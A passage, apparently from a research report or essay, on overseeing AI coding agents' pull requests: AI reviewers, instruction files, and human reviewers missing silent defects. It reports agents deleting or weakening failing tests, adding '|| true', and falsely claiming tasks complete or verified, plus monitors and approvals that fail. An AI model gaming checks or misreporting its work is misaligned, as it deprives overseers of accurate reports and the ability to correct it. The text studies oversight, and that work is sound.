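However, the last column shows a serious problem. The researchers had required at least 80% agreement with human labels on a set of 25 pull requests, and no level came close. The two human raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.154), so their labels can't show how accurate the instrument is. When they reran the instrument on identical pull requests, the researchers found that a quarter of the verdicts changed.

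The model may also have given higher scores to well-presented pull requests. Agents linked an issue in 29.7% of their requests and humans in 11.6%. The fixed rule, which ignores the description, showed no clear difference between agents and humans after adjustment. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agents' pull requests carry fewer suitable checks than people's, or better ones. The fixed rule would also give full credit to the faulty pagination fix, because it changed code and included a new test.

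### Warning signs in a pull request

Reviewers can also look for signs that the tests and checks themselves have changed. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a guide from May 2026, treats any weakening of the automated checks as a reason to block the merge until someone justifies it. An agent whose change fails can delete or skip the failing test, lower the share of code that tests must cover, or add `|| true` to a command, which makes a failure count as success. If the shop had an old test expecting two pages for 40 orders, the faulty fix would fail it, and the agent could make the test pass by changing the expected number to three. The guide recommends reading changes to test settings and build scripts before the application code.

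Duplicated helpers are another sign. Agents often write a new function without checking whether the project already has one that does the same job. Perhaps the shop's product search already has a page counter that rounds correctly, and using it would have avoided the error. GitHub suggests searching the repository for an existing version of each new helper and requiring the author to consolidate duplicates before merging, because later agents will copy them.

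The guide gives off-by-one errors in pagination as an example of bugs in code that passes every test. It calls for a test that fails on the old behaviour, and the 45-order test would do that. The guide's other suggestion, that the reviewer follow the most important path from input to output and try boundary values, would work better here. For this change, those values include 0, 20 and 40.

GitHub also warns about large pull requests with no plan, where the agent may stop responding after a long review. It gives a similar warning about automated workflows that pass text from strangers to a model and run the model's output as commands. It recommends having its own Copilot review the code first, as a prerequisite for human review and not a replacement. The guide offers practical advice rather than a tested procedure, and it gives no figures on how many faults its ten-minute routine catches.

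### Review by a second agent

There is a reasonable case for having an AI reviewer make the first pass. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. At medium effort, Opus, the strongest of the three models, rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and two of the 35 correct ones. Each review cost about nine cents. In most of the rejections across the three models, the reviewer identified the defect that the stricter test had found.

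At this setting, Opus accepted 94% of the correct patches and 47% of the wrong ones, so its approval has a strength of about 2. Suppose five in six patches are correct before review, roughly the rate for Django patches that pass the original tests. Approval then raises the odds that a patch is correct from 5:1 to about 10:1, so about 91% of accepted patches are correct, up from 83%. This is a useful improvement, but no model at any effort setting accepted fewer than 45% of the wrong patches.

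In 32 of the 55 cases, the task description may not have required what the stricter test checked, so the true miss rate may be lower. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses AI to review every change, which makes the modest results somewhat more believable.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known defects back to the pull requests that introduced them and asked agents to review those requests. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judges its reviewer by how sensible the comments sound could easily miss how few defects it finds. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what gets merged.

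Adding reviewing agents helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each accept 45% of wrong changes and err independently, about 20% of wrong changes will get past both. If they err on the same changes, 45% will still get past both. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, all 20 verdicts stayed the same.

Shared training can have a similar effect. Opus reproduced 67% of the official fixes' new lines from the task descriptions alone, so it had probably seen many of those fixes in training. Reviews that drew on such memories accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews, though harder patches might explain the difference. A different model may also remember the same public code.

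*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the choice of reviewer on 30 pieces of code and documentation with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews. Song also cites work by Kim and colleagues on multiple-choice tests, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that more accurate models made more similar errors.

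Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests in public repositories that were written by an agent and reviewed by an agent. In 208,145 of them, a reviewer was the same product as the author. Two agents of the same product may use different underlying models, but they often have similar instructions and tools.

Different models can also share assumptions because people give them the same information. If people tell both agents only that the last page is missing, both may accept `+ 1` as the fix. GitLab recommends using a different model for the review, or at least a separate session without access to the author's reasoning. It also recommends that the team write acceptance criteria before the work starts. In this example, the criterion "No customer ever sees an empty page" would be enough.

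A second agent's objection can be much stronger evidence than its agreement. If the agent reports that 40 orders produce an empty third page, anyone can check the claim by running that case, regardless of which model found it.

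## Why helping the agent is not the same as overseeing it

The shop's criterion is that no customer ever sees an empty page. If the agent reads this before changing the page count, it will probably round correctly. The criterion is then *task context*, information that helps the agent do the work. A reviewer who reads it afterwards can open the order list of a customer with exactly 40 orders and look for an empty third page. Used this way, the criterion is part of *oversight*, a person's ability to find out what an agent did, judge it against a standard, and stop or reverse it.

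Task context takes several forms. A *specification* describes what the software should do. An *instruction file*, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains standing advice about a repository, such as which command runs the tests, and many agents load it at the start of every session. *Memory* keeps notes from earlier sessions, and an agent can also retrieve documents such as manuals or old tickets. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

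| | Task context | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The agent | The person who decides about the change |
| Timing | Before and during the work | During the work and after the output exists |
| Purpose | To make a good output more likely | To find out whether this output is good, and to act if it isn't |
| Example | A note to round page counts up | A look at the list of a customer with 40 orders |
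| What failure looks like | The agent writes code that produces an empty page | Somebody accepts that code |

When context fails, somebody may still catch the bad change. When oversight fails, there is often nothing to see at the time.

### What instruction files do to success and cost

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without instruction files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written such files. They also had agents generate instruction files by running the setup commands that the agents' makers recommend. A task counted as solved if the patch passed all the tests.

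| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | SWE-bench | −0.5 points | +20% |
| An agent | New tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| The developers | New tasks | +2.4 points | At most +19% |

None of the three changes in success was statistically distinguishable from zero, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

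The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which helps explain the cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the codebase, but this did not help the agents reach the relevant files sooner. The models date from 2025 and the tasks are all in Python, which models handle well, so the files might help more with a less common language.

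Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found similarly little effect with somewhat newer models. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. In the near misses Khatri inspected, the agents seemed to lack skill more than information. For example, one task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead. But the study covers only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

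The evidence conflicts on whether these files make agents cheaper to run. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), agents with a file finished in 130 seconds on average, compared with 163 without one, and produced about 20% less text. Khatri's data suggest one way a file can save time. In a project whose full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, the file included a warning about this, and Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67. That comparison covers only a handful of tasks, but it is plausible that whether a file saves money depends on whether its advice prevents work or adds it.

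A rules file can also do harm. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four current agents a 278-word rules file and had them work on small repositories he had built. The share of his hidden tests that they passed fell from 98.2% to 90.9%, almost entirely because Codex fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule called for idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request so that, for example, a customer who clicks twice pays once. Another rule was to do exactly what the task required, and the tasks did not require these keys. Codex followed the rule about keys, while the other three agents followed the task. Codex passed every hidden test when given a neutral file of the same length, so the file's length did not cause the drop.

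In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Dhuri wrote the rules, tasks and hidden tests himself and ran each combination once, and the 11 steps come from only four repositories. The result therefore shows that this can happen with a current agent, but not how often.

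Test results may also miss the main benefit of instruction files. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) examined tasks where the existing code followed one design, the developers now wanted another, and either would pass the tests. In four open-source repositories, none of 120 runs without guidance both passed the tests and used the new design, compared with 117 of 120 runs with a rule in the instruction file. A written rule about a specific convention can therefore be very effective at making code fit the project in ways that maintainers look for but tests don't check.

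An agent that usually follows a rule may still break it in a particular change. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that an agent's compliance with a trivial instruction varied by task and declined during a session. The size and layout of the configuration file made no detectable difference, so shortening or reorganizing it is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Why better context cannot make acceptance accountable

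The case for keeping context and oversight apart can be put as a short argument.

1. Task context raises the chance that an agent's output is good.
2. To accept a change is to judge one output after it exists.
3. That judgement is accountable only if its grounds do not come solely from the party under judgement, and if the person could have refused.
4. So better context cannot by itself make acceptance accountable.

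From the evidence, the first premise looks right for specific conventions but doubtful for general advice. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, because if context fails to improve the agent's output, there is even less reason to rely on context when deciding whether to accept that output.

The second premise faces a better objection, which is that a long record of success under the same context is evidence about the next output. Suppose the shop has accepted 200 changes that its agent wrote under the same instruction file, and careful checks later found that 190 were good. The shop can then reasonably give the next similar change about a 95% chance of being good before anyone opens it. The evidence for this estimate comes from the checks rather than from the agent.

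However, every change in the group gets the same 95% chance of being correct, including the one in twenty that is wrong. Finding that one takes some information about the change itself. The record also exists only because somebody checked the earlier changes. A count of merges would show only how often people accepted changes. The record becomes less relevant when the shop switches to a new model or rewrites the file.

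The objection does show that the second premise is too narrow. A person can study the record and decide in advance to accept a class of changes, such as spelling corrections on the help pages. She is then accountable for that rule, which she bases on the checked results and the low stakes. The quality of the agent's instructions may explain those results, but it doesn't replace them as a reason to accept the changes.

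One specification can serve both the agent, which builds from it, and the reviewer, who judges by it. Improving the specification therefore helps both, which is a good reason to write it carefully. Someone might raise this as an objection to the third premise, but a building inspector works from the same regulations as the builder and still has to visit the building. Likewise, the reviewer needs evidence other than the agent's word that the work meets the specification.

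When the agent and the reviewer rely on the same standard, they can also both miss an error in it. If the shop's specification wrongly gives the free-delivery threshold as 60 euros, the agent will use 60 in both the code and its tests, and a reviewer who compares the code with the specification will approve it. Only somebody who knows what the shop promised its customers will notice the mistake.

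The last objection is that oversight adds little once agents are reliable enough. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and catches half of all wrong changes. If one change in ten is wrong, the shop spends a little under seven hours on review for each error it catches. If one in a thousand is wrong, it spends about 667 hours. That is far too long for spelling corrections, but it might be justified for code that can erase the order database.

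So the objection is a good argument against reviewing every change by hand. But the shop still needs outside evidence to accept changes, because it has to know that only one in a thousand is wrong, and neither the instruction file nor the agent's reports can establish that. Jarmak argues that a stronger model may change how often a team needs its controls without making them unnecessary. She also cites an analysis of 20,574 real sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which problems became rarer overall but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those that remained. The number of false reports may still have fallen, but their growing share suggests that they are among the slower faults to disappear.

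### The resumed agent

Jarmak recounts a practitioner's story that illustrates the third premise. An agent resumed a task after an earlier attempt had stopped. It inherited a nearly finished task list and a working folder with no uncommitted edits, but the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resumed agent also changed nothing, yet it ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete. This claim was consistent with the information in its context but false of the repository.

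Three signs of success all came from the same failed attempt. The list implied that the earlier steps were done, the clean folder implied that no work was left incomplete, and the agent reported success. A reviewer might have counted these as three separate pieces of evidence, but their agreement was not additional evidence that the work had succeeded.

More context of the same kind would probably not have helped. *Switch-SWE* (2026) describes a tool that helps agents return to unfinished tasks by supplying the requirements, the progress so far and the pending work. The tool may help an agent keep its place, but it uses only content the agent could already see, so in this case it could easily have repeated the false list. *MemTrace* (2026) ties an agent's memories to particular files and invalidates stored evidence when a file changes. This sensibly guards against stale notes, but no file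 had changed here.

Comparing the starting revision with the final one would have produced an empty diff, showing that the files had not changed. Jarmak recommends that every resumed process begin by reading the actual branch, comparing it with the recorded starting point and rerunning the checks it needs. The agent can run that comparison itself, and the result then becomes task context too. The result is trustworthy because Git computes it from the stored files, regardless of what the task list contains. It counts as oversight only if a person also sees it and can act on it.

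The story is one person's account, so it can't show how common the problem is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives a rough sense of scale. It found 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) under one setup, and 32 of 510 (about 6%) under another, in which an agent claimed to have verified its work without a relevant check after its last change. These figures are tentative because an AI assistant did the labelling and could see the overall results while doing so.

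A test result can also apply to an earlier version of the code than the one submitted. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) examined four runs by one agent on the same task. In all four, the agent found the right repair and saw the task's examples pass. In the runs that failed, the repository then changed during cleanup, so the agent submitted a different version from the one it had tested.

### Acceptance criteria that the agent has read

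If the agent read the shop's page criterion before writing the code, can the reviewer still learn anything from the code meeting it?

A check that the agent has read in advance still works as a direct check. If a customer with 40 orders sees two full pages, that customer has no empty page. But the check is less useful as a sample of the agent's work, because an agent that knows the reviewer will try 40 orders may handle 40 and still get 60 wrong. An agent can also satisfy the wording of the check and miss its purpose. For example, it could redirect anyone who opens the third page to the second, so that nobody sees an empty page but the list still shows three pages.

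Helping the agent can conflict with checking its work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent makes 100 changes, and the reviewer tests each one on a few specific cases. Every correct change passes. If the agent reads the criterion, it gets 90 changes right instead of 80. The reviewer's cases catch nine in ten wrong changes if the agent hasn't seen those cases, but only three in ten if it has.

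| What the agent reads beforehand | Correct changes | Wrong changes that pass | Correct share of passing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the criterion nor the cases | 80 | 2 of 20 | 98% |
| The criterion and the cases | 90 | 7 of 10 | 93% |
| The criterion only | 90 | 1 of 10 | 99% |

With these numbers, giving the agent everything produces more good changes but also lets more bad ones through. The best arrangement is to give the agent the criterion but hold back the cases, or to let the reviewer choose the cases after the work is finished. Khatri and Dhuri both applied the same idea in their evaluations of instruction files by keeping the deciding tests from the agents.

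Dhuri's result also shows why it matters who turns a criterion into test cases. The gap in Codex's work appeared only under tests based on someone else's reading of the rules. Dhuri concedes that his reading was one of two possible ones, so a reviewer whose tests reveal such a gap should first check whether her own criteria contradict each other.

### Reasons that a reviewer can test

Agents usually explain their changes, but an explanation may not give a reviewer the grounds they need to accept the work. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes two uses of language when people delegate work. *Cybernetic* language is meant to bring about an action, so "Pass the salt" succeeds if someone passes the salt. *Epistemic* language conveys what is the case, and it succeeds if it is accurate and the listener can check it. Both uses are legitimate. The problem is text that looks like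 an explanation but serves only to win approval.

Suppose an agent reports that two edits to the same lines conflicted and that it kept the newer version. This might be an honest account or a phrase that tends to prevent further questions, and the reviewer can't tell which from that sentence alone. If the agent adds that the older version still called a service the team has removed, the reviewer can check whether that is true.

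Lumbroso calls what a person gives an agent the *briefing leg* of delegation, and what the agent gives back the *accounting leg*. Task context is part of the briefing, while much of oversight depends on the accounting. He thinks the two support each other, because an agent that knows the purpose of an order can tell which departures from its wording would serve that purpose, and a reviewer can later use the same purpose to judge the agent's choices. This seems right, so a good brief can make oversight easier but can't replace it.

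He proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it. He calls an approval a rubber stamp if it would have been given whatever the change contained. Such an approval has a strength of 1 on the measure of evidence used earlier.

Lumbroso proposes a *reconstruction test* to find out whether a stated condition means anything. First, a person or model that took no part in the work reads only the record of the decision and predicts whether a particular change to the task would change the choice. Then the same version of the model that made the choice starts afresh from the original brief, once unchanged and once with the change, without seeing the record either time. The evaluator compares the prediction with what the model chose.

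Lumbroso's worked example is a record about how a phone app should keep its users logged in. The agent recommends tokens, digital passes that the phone stores and the system can check without consulting a central list. The main alternative is a session that a server looks up on every request. According to the record, the choice would reverse if a security review required cancelling a user's access to take effect on the next request. Lumbroso then considers four changes to the task.

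| Change to the task | Prediction from the record |
|---|---|
| The security review does require immediate cancellation | The choice switches to server sessions |
| The team adds a web version beside the phone app | The choice reopens, because phone conventions no longer decide it alone |
| The team has already built the safeguards that tokens need | The choice holds, with more confidence |
| The app gets a new colour scheme | The choice holds |

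If the model still chooses the same tokens under the first change, the stated condition may not have affected its choice. If it switches tokens because of the colours, either the record left out a reason or the model's choices are unstable. Lumbroso treats either mismatch as a reason to investigate, since missing context could also cause it.

The test is relevant to the third premise because the agent writes the record, whereas the fresh runs give the reviewer an observation that the agent did not write. But the test checks only whether the record predicts the model's choices, which can be consistently wrong. If an agent always adds one page to the count, its explanation could predict its behaviour perfectly, and customers with 40 orders would still get an empty page.

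The test also has practical difficulties. In an audit of ten such conditions from Lumbroso's own practice, all ten described what would be lost by reversing the choice, such as a week of work, but none described what would trigger a reversal. A reader can't predict anything from the loss alone. The test also needs the original brief and the same model version, so he suggests running it on occasional samples of decisions. He has not yet run it on any case, and it is still unclear whether it would improve decisions about code.

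### What a reviewer needs and an agent does not

An agent can finish the page-count task with a short ticket and access to the code. A reviewer needs more than that to judge the result, starting with the *intent* behind the ticket. The ticket mentions a missing last page, but the shop wants customers to reach all their orders without running into empty pages. The reviewer should learn this from the ticket's author or the customer's complaint. If she relies on the agent's pull request description, she will adopt any misreading in it.

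The reviewer also needs to know what the agent assumed, for example that cancelled orders count towards the total. Listing these assumptions doesn't help the agent, because they are already in its code. It helps the reviewer because a diff shows the option the agent chose but rarely the alternative. If the agent states the assumption, somebody who knows the shop can correct it in a few seconds.

Next, the report should list what the agent did not check. Lumbroso describes a convention that requires this in every completion report. A note that the agent had tried only one total, 45, would have pointed the reviewer towards the error. The list can't include cases that never came up in the agent's work, and it may be wrong, so it is only a place to start looking. The report should also identify the revision the tests ran on, so the reviewer can compare it with the one she is about to accept.

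Finally, she needs to know about *effects outside the diff*. Jarmak cites a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that planted risks in 328 workplace tasks and ran 20 combinations of models and agent software on them. In 66% of the 6,560 runs, the agent completed the task and also triggered a warning signal that the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. Because the risks were planted, this rate can't be used as an estimate for ordinary work, but it shows that she can infer little about what else an agent did from the fact that it finished the task.

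Recording every action isn't enough, because a person can't read it all. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe-GUIDE* that reviewers need to understand a project well enough to judge where a change fits and what else it may affect, and that they must be shown only selected parts of an agent's activity. When the agent deleted real orders while fixing the delivery charge, a count of the orders in the production database before and after the run would have exposed the loss faster than a log of every command.

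## How well people check agents' work, and how much they must understand

Counting the shop's orders before and after a run helps only if somebody compares the two numbers and understands what the difference means. Because reviewers can feel careful without checking much, or check a lot without finding the fault, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured feeling, action and result separately. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what she visibly did, such as reading the code or running an example of her own. *Effective oversight* is whether she found and fixed the fault. A reviewer of the shop's page-count fix could rerun the agent's two tests, open one customer's order list and feel sure of the result, while customers with 40 orders would still get an empty page.

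### An experiment with silent defects

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees checked less when a task seemed unimportant or they were in a hurry, and one stopped checking closely once the AI had done a good job. Some chose to check less, but others realised only afterwards that they had barely looked. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

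The experiment that followed had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six small programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a *silent defect* (a fault that no failed test or error message reveals), and one with a fault that made the supplied checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

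Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising because a comment explained each one and they couldn't hand in the task until the checks passed. They resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result.

| What the code should do | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
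| List who attended each class | Lists a member once, even if she attended two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Give each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list without duplicates | Keeps the first request in the file instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Leaves "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
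| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The defect participants missed most often was a wrong comparison (`<=` where the code needed `<`), the same kind of one-character mistake as the shop's delivery bug.

Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had resolved the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. A reviewer's confidence is therefore very weak evidence that a change has no silent defects.

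Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. Differences between people's ratings were a poor guide to who had checked more. If this holds at work, it may be better to ask reviewers "Did you check this as carefully as you usually do?" than "Are you sure?"

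Participants who rated their Python skill higher also resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with detection, so the study provides no evidence that such experience makes up for not knowing Python.

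### Where the checking broke down

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues used messages, test code and activity logs to trace how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | What happened to those that stopped just before |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the required checks | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
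| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 | 23 stayed generic, such as rerunning the supplied example |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 tested a different risk |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence and misread it |
| A successful fix | 26 | 4 found the defect but did not manage to fix it |

Participants fixed another two defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

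The largest loss came from generic checks. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds. Testing a 30-euro charge followed by a 30-euro refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Some participants left the choice of test cases to the agent by asking it to cover edge cases or write tests. That can work if the person knows what the tests cover, but a general request to "check the code" doesn't specify which cases matter.

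Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the extra time probably went into fixing it. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate whether they had caught it. A team that judged its reviewers by their visible activity could therefore easily misjudge them.

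Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Resolution then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised defects much more often. Practice may explain some of the gain, and one participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap in the questions, a warning that a reviewer at the shop would rarely get.

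Visible failures may sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, reviewers of a fairly reliable agent may be more likely to miss its silent defects, because those defects will usually follow correct work.

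The 39% does not estimate how many faults maintainers miss, because the tasks were single Python functions with planted defects and no participant was reviewing a codebase they looked after. Some also put in less effort because nothing was at stake. A maintainer may know from experience that billing code tends to go wrong in refunds, which would help her choose a targeted check, the step at which the largest group of attempts stopped. But she may also have to review an 800-line diff. The figure also depends heavily on the choice of defects, as the range from 8% to 75% shows.

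### Whether a person's approval ensures control

Many teams require a person to approve agents' work so that bad work cannot enter the trusted state. This works only if nothing can enter without approval and the reviewer rejects bad work. A platform can enforce the approval requirement, but rejecting bad work depends on the reviewer's ability to tell it from good work.

Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 changes, and ten have silent defects. A reviewer who catches 39% of the defective changes stops about four and approves the other six. Review is still worth having because about four fewer defects reach customers, but the six bad changes get the same approval as the 90 good ones. If all ten defects are boundary errors like the one with the class times, she probably stops one.

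Reviewers can reject good work as well as accept bad work, so a fair test has to measure both mistakes. Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured both in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, a study of 86 Python programmers. An *assertion* is a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that people review assertions instead of the full code, because assertions are much shorter. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a model-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly.

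They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in their judgments of both. The strength of their acceptance, meaning how many times as likely they were to accept a correct assertion as an incorrect one, is 0.74 / 0.51, or about 1.5. If five in six assertions (83%) are correct to begin with, about 88% of those that such a judge accepts will be correct.

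The errors could be subtle. In one of the paper's examples, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion should skip only the comparison of a number with itself, but it skips every pair with equal values, so it would fail on a correct answer if the list contains the same number twice.

Natural-language explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Poor explanations led to lower accuracy than good ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25. The functions were short and came from a public benchmark, and the assertions came from older models, so the exact percentages may not apply to pull requests. Still, this experiment and *Looks Fine to Me* used different tasks, and in both, people were confident but missed about half of the errors or more.

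The shop's owner can control her agent without catching every fault. She can limit what it may touch, refuse a feature she doesn't want, and revert a change when customers complain. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge. Those powers come from permissions, knowledge of what the shop needs, and the ability to undo a change. But requiring a person's approval adds protection against silent defects only to the extent that the person can find them.

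Two well-known problems can make it harder to find mistakes in agents' work. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. The other is fatigue, because checking someone else's work takes effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with understanding code raised people's workload at every code size and experience level. The paper attributes this to having to manage the AI as well as understand the code. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described the same burden: "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". It is still unclear how much either problem affects reviews of agents' pull requests, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of both.

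### What helps people find faults

One approach is to add a *cognitive forcing function* to the review, which is a step that makes a person think before relying on a machine's answer, for instance by asking why the answer might be wrong. Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI but did not eliminate it. Explanations did not reduce it. The experiment did not involve code review. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the steps that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

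For code review, the natural place for such a step is the move from generic to targeted checks, where the largest group in *Looks Fine to Me* stopped. A platform could ask the reviewer to name one input that might break the change, run it, and record the result. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents' pull requests. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to answer with meaningless text, and that adding the step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave even less time for the changes that need thought.

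Concrete tests may also make judging easier. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who worked with generated tests reported less mental demand and effort while evaluating AI-written code. It is probably easier to judge "40 orders should make two pages" than a rule that covers every possible number of orders, which may explain the poor results for generated assertions. Neither study compared tests and assertions directly.

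Teams could also plant faults in the code. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom system that inserted small, realistic bugs into AI-written code so that students would get used to checking it. The paper covers 2,636 student sessions, but students fixing exercises are very different from maintainers reviewing pull requests. In a working team, planted faults would also show what share of known faults reviewers catch. Someone would have to make sure the faults were removed before the merge.

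It is also unclear what reviewers should see besides the diff. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment in which developers review agents' changes using either the diff alone or the diff plus the original prompt, a short rationale or the full session record. The experiment would measure the defects they find, their false alarms, whether they accept the right changes and how long they take. Until someone runs such an experiment, a team that adds an agent's summary to every pull request doesn't know whether the summary helps reviewers or only makes them more confident.

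### Code that nobody involved has fully understood

Reviewers could once assume that developers understood the changes they submitted because they had written them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that understanding when an agent writes the code. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some students used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

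The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, their better starting code gave them little advantage. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less, though this is only an association.

Among students who used the agent, those with weaker web skills submitted code about as accurate as that of stronger students, but they understood it less well. Working code was therefore poor evidence that the person who submitted it could explain it. The students did not know they would be questioned, and a developer who expects to maintain the code might read it more closely. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

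### Accepting software without reading its code

The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied could not have understood the code however closely she read it, so she relied on other controls, several of which she added after something had gone wrong. She approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code, tried out changes on the staging copy, and had a second agent review them. From time to time, she had the wider system audited by agents that had not seen the development conversation. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without showing any of them the others' answers.

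She also checked the tests themselves, telling the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes". She had failures recreated on purpose to confirm that the matching checks failed, much as mutation testing does. Each confirmed fault led to a search for similar ones and, where it made sense, a new test.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four outside sources, including lists of common security weaknesses and US rules for protecting health data. Nobody had consulted these sources when building up the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items, or 82%. This is impressive for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure, because a check can cover an item and still be bad. The models had probably also seen these public lists in training.

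The known failures were mostly in things that she could not see for herself.

| Reassuring sign | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Backup monitors found that the intermediate steps had happened | This did not establish that a usable backup existed |
| An audit reported no failure | It had stopped running |
| A report showed the share of checks that passed | It left out checks that returned no result |

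Missing results are easy to overlook. If 16 of 20 checks return a result and all 16 pass, a report that counts only returned results shows 100%, although four checks may never have run. In the most serious incident, a monitor that was allowed to act on its findings wrongly flagged a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

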